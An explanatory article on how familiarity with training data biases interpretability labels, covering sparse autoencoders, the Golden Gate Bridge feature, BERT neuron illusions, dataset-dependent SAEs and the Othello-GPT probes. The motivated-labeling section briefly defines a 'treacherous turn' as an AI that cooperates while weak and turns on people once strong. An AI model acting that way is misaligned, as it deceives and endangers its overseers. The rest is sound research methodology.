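# How Researchers' Familiarity with Training Data Biases Interpretability Conclusions

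## How features get their labels, and where prior knowledge enters

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs by examining what happens inside them. A neural network is a large system of simple numerical units whose settings come from training on data. No programmer decides in advance what each unit will do, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. They observe which inputs activate a part of the network, look for what those inputs have in common, and give the part a short label, such as "French text" or "errors in code".

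The labeler, the person or model that writes the label, usually knows a good deal beforehand. This prior knowledge, or familiarity, can concern the content of the data, such as knowing that a collection of text is full of court judgments. It can concern the rule that generated the data, as when a researcher writes a program that produces addition problems and then trains a network on them. It can also be knowledge of a published answer, when a paper has already labeled this part of the network. Each of these is a good source of guesses, but a guess may seem confirmed when the evidence merely fails to contradict it. Few studies have compared labelers with and without such knowledge, so much of the evidence about its effects comes from individual cases and from research on related problems.

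### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A neuron is a unit of the network that takes a weighted sum of numbers from other units and uses it to produce a number, called its activation. Language models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each neuron produces a new activation for every token.

Many neurons are hard to label because they become active for more than one kind of thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons. Each combination is a direction in the space of activations, defined by how active each neuron is relative to the others. Interpretability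 researchers call a neuron or a direction a feature when they treat it as a unit of meaning.

To find these directions, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the first. Write x for the list of activations at one token. The SAE's first layer computes a feature activation fᵢ(x) for every feature in a large dictionary and sets any negative result to zero. Its second layer then tries to rebuild x as a sum:

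x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and b is a constant. Training reduces both the squared error of the reconstruction and a penalty that grows with the feature activations. The penalty drives most activations to zero, so a few features account for each token. Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used dictionaries of up to about 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production language models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

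Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses no verbal descriptions of features. It produces a numbered list of directions, and which directions appear depends on choices such as dictionary size. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, cites a finding that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data.

### From a dataset to a label

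*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into decomposing a network, describing its components and validating the descriptions. An SAE does the decomposing. The feature that Templeton and colleagues labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" (number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet) illustrates the other two steps.

They first ran text from The Pile and Common Crawl, two standard research collections, through the model instead of using Anthropic's internal training data. Neither collection contained the specially formatted conversations on which Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude, and the team warned that features for such conversations might not show up clearly. Knowledge of the data already matters at this step, because it guides the choice of text, which limits the labels anyone can arrive at. *Automatically Interpreting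 Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of how large this effect is. The researchers ran a sample of 10 million tokens through Gemma 2 9B, a language model, and an SAE with 131,000 features per layer. When the sample came from one broad collection of text, 15% of the features never became active, compared with 1% when it came from a collection closer to the SAE's training data.

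A program then sorts the texts by how strongly they activate the feature, and the researchers read the ones at the top, called the top-activating examples. For this feature, Templeton and colleagues showed passages from the top 20, and these passages name the bridge outright. They also sampled texts at random from evenly spaced bands of activation strength. The sorting is mechanical, but researchers have to judge how far down the list to read. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on top-activating examples tend to be concise and specific but miss the rest of the distribution. Labels based on examples from every level of activation can be so broad that they convey almost nothing.

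Then someone writes the label, the step that familiarity can influence most. Sharkey and colleagues object that interpreting top-activating examples relies on human prior beliefs, so interpreters may project their own understanding onto a model that uses unfamiliar concepts. The danger looks small for the bridge feature because the passages are so explicit. But a labeler who knew that the collection held a lot of travel writing might have chosen "San Francisco tourism", and anyone who has read the paper can no longer label this feature independently.

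Knowing the rule that generated the data matters most for networks trained on artificial tasks. Sharkey and colleagues recall a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person might do such sums with simple carries, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect, because they could work out the right answers from the rule but not how the network reached them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), a call for shared reviewing guidelines, warns against a bias for elegant algorithms. In its example, a model learning ordinary addition may map a pair of digits to their sum and ignore any carry from the column before, because that is right often enough to improve its predictions.

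Templeton and colleagues tested their labels by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each label fitted the text. It rated roughly 1,000 activations per feature on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations matched the label "Golden Gate Bridge" very well, while weaker ones also occurred on text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. When the team then held the feature at ten times its highest observed activation, the Claude model under study began to describe itself as the bridge. This is better evidence for the label than more examples would be, because the label came from texts on which the feature was active, and the intervention took place in conversations where it otherwise would not have been.

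It is harder to test whether the feature becomes active whenever the bridge comes up. Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring this because it is difficult to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way. A person who already has the label in mind will tend to write sentences that the label suggests. As a basic check, they used the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, and the feature had the highest average activation of all features in every language. Other labels do less well on this kind of test. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a feature that is active only on apostrophes but not on all of them, so the label "apostrophes" fits everything that activates the feature but is a poor guide to when it will be active.

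The last step is the report, where a short label describes the whole range of a feature's activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to the label given to the bridge feature. Anthropic's own scoring rated the median text that activates this feature as irrelevant to the bridge. The essay proposes that the public feature pages state what share of activations each band contains. One reply in the discussion was that strong activations matter more for the model's output, a point that Templeton and colleagues also make. The label seems sound for strong activations but doubtful for the feature as a whole. This dispute is about sampling, and it would arise even if the labeler had no prior knowledge.

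### Confirmation bias, pareidolia and motivated labeling

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or weigh evidence in favor of a hypothesis one already holds. In a classic 1960 demonstration, the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. He told them whether each set fitted. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two", proposed sets that matched their guess, such as 8-10-12 or 20-22-24, and confidently announced their rule after hearing that these fitted. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. They could have discovered their mistake by proposing a set such as 1-2-3, which broke their guess but fitted the actual rule.

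A labeler who checks a label only against texts that fit it is in the same position. Templeton and colleagues avoided this when labeling another feature, which was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python program. The feature was active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it did not detect typing errors in general. It was also active on a division by zero and on invalid input to a function, so it was not limited to misspellings. The team therefore labeled it "code error".

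Pareidolia is seeing a meaningful pattern where none exists, such as a face in a cloud. Unlike confirmation bias, it does not require a prior hypothesis, though familiarity can influence which patterns people see. Sharkey and colleagues note that top-activating examples often suggest plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions in a network's activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for a full analysis that produces an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. The term comes from a well-known demonstration of false positives in neuroscience.

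Motivated labeling means choosing or wording labels to suit the result one wants to report. It is hard for outsiders to establish, because several wordings may fit the same examples. Templeton and colleagues present one feature in their main text as "treacherous turns", an AI safety term for a system that cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. The examples they print include a company's bait-and-switch after a takeover, a platform that brings in advertisements once it dominates its market, and a prosecutor who goes back on a promise. Their appendix lists the same feature as "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event". Both labels fit, but the shorter one makes the feature sound much more relevant to dangerous AI. Nothing in the paper suggests that anyone chose it for effect, and Templeton and colleagues caution readers against making much of the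 mere existence of such features.

All three of these errors come from the person or model doing the reading, whereas a dataset artifact comes from the data and would mislead even an unbiased reader. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, construct an example from translation into Spanish, where "the doctor" requires a choice of grammatical gender. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that a neuron makes the model choose the masculine article "el". The neuron might detect doctors, which would mean the model infers gender from profession, or it might detect men, which would be unobjectionable. Both labels predict exactly the same activations on that data.

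Blind rating, in which people judge material without knowing the facts that could sway them, would not help with this problem. Researchers can tell whether the feature tracks the profession or the gender only by testing it on new sentences, such as ones about a woman who is a doctor or a man who is a baker. Familiarity with the data helps here, because someone who knows that the data tie the profession to the gender also knows which sentences to write.

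### When prior knowledge helps and when it misleads

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows what prior knowledge can properly contribute. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the label is right, divided by its probability if the rival label is right.

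In a hypothetical case, two researchers are studying a feature that detects either legal text or formal style. One starts at odds of 1:9 that it detects legal text. The other has spent months with a collection full of contracts and starts at 1:1. Both read the same top-activating examples, which are clauses and court opinions, and judge them twice as likely under "legal text" as under "formal style". The ratio is only 2:1 because legal writing is nearly always formal, so either label predicts much of what they see.

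The researchers then run a contrast test, using texts that fit only one of the two labels: a chatty post about an eviction notice, which is legal but informal, and a diplomatic letter, which is formal but not about law. The feature passes if it is active on the first kind of text and inactive on the second. Suppose that a legal-text feature would pass this test 20 times in 21 and a formal-style feature once in 21. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of the legal-text label, and a failure has a ratio of 1/20.

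| | Starting odds | After the top-activating examples | Contrast test passed | Contrast test failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 1:9 | 2:9 | 40:9 | 1:90 |
| Second researcher | 1:1 | 2:1 | 40:1 | 1:10 |

After seeing only the examples, the first researcher gives "legal text" a probability of about 18% and the second about 67%. Although they have seen the same evidence, only the second is likely to write the label down. The figures rise to 82% and 98% if the label then passes the contrast test, and fall to 1% and 9% if it fails. The second researcher's odds remain nine times the first's because both multiply their odds by the same numbers, but after the test that difference no longer determines which label either of them prefers.

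Whether the second researcher was right to start with even odds depends on where those odds came from. If earlier work on the same network had found that about half of comparable features detected legal text, even odds were reasonable, and the first researcher was too sceptical. If the odds came only from months of reading contracts, while the network had trained on a much wider range of text, they reflected the researcher's reading and provided little information about the network.

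Confirmation bias distorts the likelihood ratio. A labeler can choose tests that both labels would pass, such as another hundred court opinions, and treat each pass as support even though the ratio is close to 1. Or the labeler can read an ambiguous passage as legal because they expect legal text, which counts the prior knowledge twice, once in the starting odds and again in the evidence. The arithmetic also assumes that one of the two labels is right. A label that nobody has thought of is not in the comparison, so no result can raise its odds. This may be the most serious of the three limits for a network that uses unfamiliar concepts.

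### Intuition and falsifiable hypotheses

Leavitt and Morcos raised this worry early and in general terms in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020). They argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition, and that vivid pictures of what a network responds to can make people feel strongly that they understand it, whether or not the pictures are faithful to the network. They wrote that visual inspection invites cherry-picking, intentional or not, and can serve as a "Rorschach test" that reinforces a researcher's biases.

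One of their two case studies concerned saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered for a decision. In one experiment they cite, seeing these maps did not make people better at predicting what the network would do. The other case study concerned single neurons selected because their responses were neat and easy to name. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues found that networks with more class-selective neurons did not generalize better, and sometimes generalized worse. Another group switched off a well-known "sentiment neuron" and found that the network detected sentiment almost as well without it. These cases are evidence of weak measurement and untested assumptions, because researchers had accepted an appealing description before checking whether it mattered to how the network worked. Neither case study compares researchers who knew the data well with researchers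 who did not, and the remark about the Rorschach test is a warning that is not based on an experiment with labelers.

Leavitt and Morcos wanted to keep intuition as the source of hypotheses, but to turn each intuition into a hypothesis that a result could refute. In their example, the claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to refute. "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" is testable, but finding them would show little. It is better to predict that test accuracy will fall when researchers switch such neurons off. The strongest version predicts where accuracy will fall and by how much. Switching off neurons selective for curves should reduce accuracy on images that contain round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. This version also includes a competing hypothesis: if the network relies more on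 directions that run across many neurons, then removing those directions should do more harm. The contrast test for legal text follows the same pattern, since researchers state in advance what each label predicts and which result would count against it. Preregistration goes further by putting the hypotheses, the analysis and the pass marks in writing before anyone sees the data.

Many researchers now share this worry. Sharkey and colleagues call the conflation of hypotheses with conclusions "regrettably" commonplace in the field. Lee and colleagues credit recent work with making claims that an intervention could refute, but judge that many current interpretations still fall short, partly because several different features can appear to drive the same behavior. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* treats subjective human scoring as a red flag when it is the main form of validation.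 Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, question the earlier choice of what to label. They argue that no measurement of a network is neutral, and that researchers should treat even the decision to explain a behavior through neurons, features or circuits (sets of components said to carry out a behavior together) as a hypothesis to test. Most of this criticism is based on methods that gave misleading results. Much less has been written about familiarity itself, and the remark by Sharkey and colleagues about human prior beliefs is one of the few that address it directly.

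## BERT neurons whose meaning changed with the dataset

A neuron's label describes the texts its labeler has read, which come from a particular dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues examined what happens to the label when the dataset changes. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns text into lists of numbers that other programs can use for tasks such as search. The researchers studied the final, 768-neuron layer of BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions.

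The researchers took sentences from four text corpora and ranked the sentences in each corpus separately by how strongly they activated a neuron. Annotators read the top-activating sentences and described any pattern they saw. They also read sets of randomly chosen sentences, which let the researchers gauge how much pareidolia to expect. The annotators knew which corpus they were reading, but not whether a set was top-activating or random.

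A neuron could seem to stand for a single, simple concept within one corpus, but annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the corpora. The paper illustrates this with neuron 221 in three corpora. The same thing happened with linear combinations of neurons, which is what the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are. The average shows that change was common, but the paper does not report how often a label from one corpus still applied in another. The average also depends on how finely annotators divide patterns, since "football" and "sport" could count as one pattern or two.

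The same neuron can get different labels from different datasets. Suppose a neuron's activation rises by 2 if a sentence mentions sport, by 2 if it contains a date and by 2 if it is a question. In an encyclopedia, which has hardly any questions, the top sentences report matches and give their dates, so the label is "sporting events with dates". On a question-and-answer site where dates are rare, the top sentences are all questions about sport, but the labeler writes only "sport" because everything on the site is a question. In a collection of novels with little sport and few dates, the label is "questions". Each label fits the top sentences from its dataset but leaves out part of the neuron's rule.

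### Why the top sentences resemble each other

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to two main causes. One is the geometry of BERT's embedding space, where each sentence is a point and a neuron's activation is the point's position along one axis. Sentences with similar content tend to lie close together, so the few farthest along an axis are often near each other and look alike, even if the axis as a whole doesn't represent a single concept.

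The other cause is that any one corpus contains only a narrow range of the sentences possible in English. Different corpora occupy different regions of BERT's embedding space, so a different group of similar sentences activates the neuron most strongly in each. The paper also lists annotator error, which the random sets help to measure.

The paper distinguishes three kinds of concept that a direction can track. A global concept holds for text of every kind. A dataset-level concept holds throughout one dataset but not in others. A local concept holds only in a small region of the space, such as around the top-activating sentences, and fails elsewhere in the same dataset. All three can produce a coherent list of top examples, so a labeler cannot tell from that list which one is present. Reading sentences from lower down the ranking can expose a local concept, but only a change of dataset can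 expose a dataset-level one. The "Golden Gate Bridge" label fit less well lower down the ranking, but it still fit when Templeton and colleagues changed the language of the text.

### What the study leaves open about familiarity

The study is good evidence that the dataset shapes the label. It does not test whether knowing the corpus made the annotators' labels worse, because all of them knew it. Testing this would require a second group of annotators who read the same sentences without knowing where they came from.

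The effect also occurs in image models, even when a program interprets the neurons instead of a person. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied a network that classifies scenes. They used NetDissect, a program that labels neurons by comparing their activations with objects that people have marked in a set of images. When they ran it with two different datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, 60 of 123 neurons received very different labels.

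Neuron 239, for example, was labeled "pool table" on ADE20k, with a matching score of 0.069, and "horse" on Pascal, with a score of 0.171. Neuron 384 was labeled "washing machine" on one dataset and "bicycle" on the other. The concept from the other dataset usually scored below 0.04, the program's threshold for a match, which suggests that such neurons don't simply respond to both concepts. The researchers suspect that the labels changed because the datasets have different contents. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. A second method, which learns a direction for a concept from labeled images, gave a similar result. The directions it learned for the same concept from the two datasets were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.078 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle).

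NetDissect assigns labels automatically, so familiarity cannot explain them. What the annotators knew may also have had little effect on the BERT result. But familiarity could make this kind of error harder to notice. Someone who has read much of a corpus knows its recurring topics, so they can quickly think of a label that nothing in the corpus contradicts. They are also likely to take their test sentences from the same corpus, where a dataset-level label will pass every time. And if they chose the corpus because it is rich in the concept they hoped to find, that concept is more likely to appear among the neuron's top-activating sentences.

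Knowing the corpus can also help a labeler avoid mistakes. If nine in ten sentences in a corpus are questions, ten sentences drawn at random will all be questions about 35% of the time, so ten questions at the top of the ranking mean very little. If only one sentence in ten is a question, the chance is one in ten billion. A labeler who knows these proportions can discount the pattern in the first corpus and treat it as strong evidence in the second. The BERT study cannot show whether this benefit outweighs the harm.

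### Averages that hide opposite effects

Interventions can have the same problem, even though they test what a feature does to the model's output instead of what its top examples have in common. Researchers still choose the prompts on which to intervene, and they usually report the average effect. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, describes how such an average can support a hypothesis that is false for part of the dataset.

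One of its two cases concerns a task in which a model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Interventions on the whole dataset suggested that a certain SAE feature was involved in the task. The activations showed that it took part only when the repeated name came first, as in this example, and not when the sentence began "When Mary and John". The other case concerns a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its answers one way, here on gun rights. The average answer shifted smoothly as they added more of the vector, but on a significant fraction of examples it pushed the answer the opposite way.

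When subgroups respond in opposite ways, the mix of prompts can decide the sign of the result. Suppose that a steering vector raises a score by 2 points on statements and lowers it by 3 points on questions. If p is the share of statements in the dataset, then

average effect = 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

| Statements | Questions | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | +1 |
| 60% | 40% | 0 |
| 40% | 60% | −1 |

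Two teams could use the same model and vector, calculate correctly, and still disagree, with one reporting that the vector works and the other that it backfires. Neither average describes the effect on any single prompt. This measurement flaw exists regardless of what the researchers knew. Familiarity could matter when researchers write their own prompts, because their idea of a typical example determines p without their noticing.

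The note recommends reporting the variance along with the average. A large variance is a sign that examples differ in some way, but it doesn't identify the difference. The note also cautions against trying one explanation after another until one fits, since some subgroup will usually look different by chance. It is safer to name the subgroups before looking at the results.

### Whether SAE features depend on the training corpus

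Bolukbasi and colleagues interpreted the same neuron using different text. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the choice of text also affects which features there are to label. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the activations of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, with the same settings and 32,768 features each. One used The Pile, which is mostly web text, and the other used a million chat conversations.

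They then tried to rebuild a known target, the "refusal direction", which is the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. They needed more than 32 features from the web-text SAE to do better than one feature from the chat SAE. The most important chat feature was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The most important web-text feature often responded to the end of an assistant's reply, and the second most important to line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The researchers attribute this to harmful requests being rare on the web, so that an SAE with a limited dictionary does not devote a feature to them. The corpus also mattered more than the version of the model. An SAE trained on chat text with the base model did better than one trained on web text with the chat model.

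However, they trained only one SAE on each corpus, and SAEs trained on the same corpus can learn different features if they start from different random numbers, which are set by a "seed". Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two large SAEs trained on the same data for the same model, Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Any claim about the corpus's effect therefore needs a comparison in which only the seed differs.

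Two studies compared SAEs trained on different datasets. In *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (2025), Seonglae Cho trained SAEs for GPT-2 small, an older language model, on several corpora. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, and five training sets built from 13 datasets. Both studies counted a feature as shared if its direction closely matched that of a feature in the other SAE.

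| Study | What differed | Features shared |
|---|---|---|
| Cho | Seed only | About 55% |
| Cho | Corpus | 6–29% |
| Peng and colleagues | Seed only, 4,096 features | 87% |
| Peng and colleagues | Seed only, 32,768 features | 54.5% |
| Peng and colleagues | Corpus, 16,384 features | 26–59% |

In Cho's experiments, the corpus clearly mattered more than the seed. The lowest figure comes from comparing TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic stories, with a broad web collection, and the highest comes from two broad collections. Peng and colleagues' figures are harder to compare because the researchers did not vary the seed at the size they used for the corpus test. Some of their training sets also overlapped, which probably raises the upper end of the range. Still, the seed seems to account for part of the mismatch and the corpus for much of the rest.

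The corpus can also affect how repeatable an SAE is. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. For Pythia 2.8B, a pair shared 29% of its features when trained on text the model had generated and 13% when trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions unlike Pythia's training text. In other models, ordinary web text did no worse overall than model-generated text.

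SAEs trained on different corpora may learn different features because a concept is too rare in one corpus for the SAE to learn a feature for it. The features that SAE does learn may still be sound. A more serious possibility is that an SAE learns a feature because a concept is common in the corpus, even though the model doesn't use it. Peng and colleagues favor the milder explanation. They assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of features, using only a few at a time, and prove that under certain conditions an SAE first recovers the features most common in its corpus. SAEs trained on different corpora should then share the features that are common in both. This is what they found, whereas principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data, had a median overlap of only 1% on the same corpora. The result makes it unlikely that SAE features are merely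 products of the corpus. It is weaker evidence about the features without a match, and it comes from embedding models, which may differ from chat models.

Changing the text after training may do less damage. *SharedSAE* (2026) trained a single dictionary for four language models on educational web pages, then tested it on Wikipedia. The models agreed with each other about as well as before, but this agreement doesn't show that people have labeled the features correctly.

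### Labels with a stated scope

A label can arguably be useful even if it doesn't hold on every dataset. A hospital that wants to understand how a model handles clinical questions has little reason to care what the model's features do on song lyrics. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, go further and recommend training SAEs on a single domain. They trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on 195,000 medical questions and answers. On medical text, these SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance in activations than general SAEs of the same size, and they produced features with labels such as "infectious mononucleosis". *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) combines the two approaches by adding a second SAE, trained on a specialist subject, to a general one.

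The objection is sound, and Ramaswamy and colleagues draw much the same conclusion when they write that such explanations apply only to images like those in the dataset that produced them. But stating the scope correctly is difficult. For a local concept, even "in Wikipedia text" is too broad, so the scope has to include the range of activations that someone has checked. When a program scores the label, the scope should also include the corpus used for scoring. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) treats this corpus as a possible source of variation in automated scores and compares four corpora, from mixed web text to computer code.

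Researchers also can't find the limits of a label without testing it on other material. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), Heindrich and colleagues tested SAE features that separated questions a model could answer from ones it could not. The features worked inconsistently on new datasets. Before that test, "answerable question" would have seemed a reasonable label without any restriction.

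A label is most likely to lose its stated scope when other people reuse it. "Horse, in Pascal images" accurately describes neuron 239 and may be enough for someone sorting similar photographs. "Horse" on its own is a claim about every image the network might process, and the ADE20k result counts against it.

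## The Othello network: black and white, or mine and yours

BERT's neurons got different labels when the text changed. Even when the data and the network stay the same, researchers can reach a wrong conclusion by looking for the right thing but describing it in terms that don't match how the network represents it. A well-known case involves the board game Othello.

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs flip to the player's color. Because a move can flip discs several squares away, reconstructing the board from a list of moves takes some work.

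### A network that saw only moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked in *Emergent World Representations* whether a network that learns to predict sequences only memorizes surface statistics or also represents the process that produces them. They trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models), to predict the next move in a game of Othello. The model had eight layers, each with 512 activations for every move.

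The input was a list of moves, with one symbol for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc (the four center squares start full). Nothing in the input showed that the squares form a grid or that discs have colors. The main network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another version without the games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

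### Probing for black, white and empty

Li and colleagues used probes to test whether the network represented the board. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from a network's activations. Whoever trains it has to supply the correct answers, so they must decide beforehand how to describe the property. Li and colleagues described each square as black, white or empty, and used a program to compute the answers from the moves.

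They tried linear and nonlinear probes. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum, so it works only if each answer has its own direction in activation space. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer of units that set negative sums to zero, which lets it combine activations in ways a single weighted sum cannot.

Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The best linear probe was wrong 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% for a linear probe on an untrained network. The untrained network provides a random-network baseline, which is needed because probes can partly succeed even on networks that have learned nothing. The best nonlinear probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, against about 25% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network did represent the board, but in a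 way that appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

They then tested whether the network used this information. In each of 1,000 test positions, they chose a square and adjusted the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe classified that square differently. If the network relied on this information, its predictions should then match the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 if they had not changed. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce.

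This is strong evidence that the network used the information the probe had found, but much weaker evidence that the encoding was nonlinear. The procedure changes whatever activations the probe depends on, and a nonlinear probe can also depend on a linear encoding.

### The same board, described by turn

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), Nanda reported that linear probes work on the same network if they classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then published a fuller study, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Wattenberg also co-wrote the original paper. The table gives each probe's accuracy at its best layer.

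| Probe | Description of each square | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

Some algebra shows how changing the description can make so much difference. For an occupied square, let s be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. Then st is +1 when the disc belongs to the player to move ("mine") and −1 when it belongs to the opponent ("yours").

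| Player to move | Disc | t | s | st |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 (mine) |
| Black | White | +1 | −1 | −1 (yours) |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 (yours) |
| White | White | −1 | −1 | +1 (mine) |

Suppose the network stores st along one direction. No probe, linear or otherwise, can recover s from st alone, because st = +1 goes with a black disc in the first row and a white disc in the last.

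The linear probe still fails when the turn t is added. It would need a sum a + b·st + c·t that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. In the two rows with black discs, the sums are a + b + c and a − b − c, which add up to 2a, so a must be positive. In the two rows with white discs, the sums are a − b + c and a + b − c, which also add up to 2a, so a must be negative. No choice of a, b and c satisfies both conditions.

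A nonlinear probe can solve the problem easily, since s = |st + t| − 1 in every row, and two units that set negative sums to zero are enough to compute an absolute value. Nanda guessed that the original nonlinear probe had learned something like this, combining whose turn it is with whose disc it is. In that case, the complexity would lie in the probe's translation back to black and white, and the network's own encoding would be simple.

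The algebra also explains why the original linear probe scored poorly. A probe that identified every empty square but assigned disc colors at random would be wrong on 23.5% of squares, half of the 47% that are occupied. The linear black-and-white probes had error rates of 20.4% in the first study and 25% in the second, so they had learned little about color.

If t is fixed, however, s and st differ at most by a sign. A linear probe trained only on black's turns should therefore succeed, and so should one trained only on white's turns, with its directions reversed. Nanda found that both probes were nearly perfect and that each was almost the negative of the other. Training a single probe on both players' turns had hidden this pattern.

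Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg repeated the intervention in a simpler form. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. Their method averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method and 2.72 with no intervention. This result matters more than the small gain in probe accuracy because it shows that the network responds to the linear directions.

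Their results confirm the original finding that no linear probe distinguishes black pieces from white ones well. The mistake was to infer that the network had no simple linear representation of the board, however the pieces were labeled.

### How the idea arose

According to Nanda's account, the new description came from looking inside the network. He took the first 30 moves of a game and made a copy with a different last move, so that a certain square was a legal next move in one version but not the other. He then copied the activations of individual neurons from the network's run on one version into its run on the other. Copying a single layer 5 neuron's activation restored 75% of the difference in the network's prediction for that square.

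Next, Nanda looked at the 30 moves, out of about 3,000, that most activated the neuron. In some, square D1 was black and E2 was white, while in others the colors were the other way round. Within a game, the neuron tended to be active on every other move. When he reversed the colors on alternate moves, the examples all showed the same pattern, with an opponent's disc on D1 and one of the player's own on E2. The two squares lie on a diagonal along which the player can trap the disc at D1. Nanda does not remember exactly what made him try reversing the colors, but his notes from the time include the line "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based". Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, later suggested the clearer terms "my" and "their" color.

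Nanda knew nothing about Othello at the start, though he spent up to an hour playing it against a computer and found this very useful. He did strongly expect networks to represent simple features as directions. He admits he was glad not to have to abandon this view, so confirmation bias was a risk for him too. But the probes and the interventions could both have failed. Others disagreed at the time about what the outcome would be. By Nanda's account, Olah had preregistered a prediction that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of a linear code, while Wattenberg thought the code really was nonlinear.

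### What knowing the game contributed

The researchers needed to know Othello to discover that the network represents a board. The network received only a list of symbols, and someone who didn't know these were Othello moves would have had little reason to look for 64 squares with three possible states each. The researchers also used the rules to calculate the correct state of every square, and they could not have trained a probe without those labels.

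The usual human description of the board hid how simply the network encoded it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg call this an example of "projecting our preconceptions", since a description that seems sensible to a person may not suit a model. People watching a game see black and white discs, whose colors stay the same when the turn passes. The network has to predict moves for both sides, and the same rule applies to each once the discs are labeled "mine" and "yours". This relative description was already familiar, since the rules of Othello are also written in terms of trapping the opponent's discs. So the researchers needed to try another part of what they already knew about the game, rather than know less about it.

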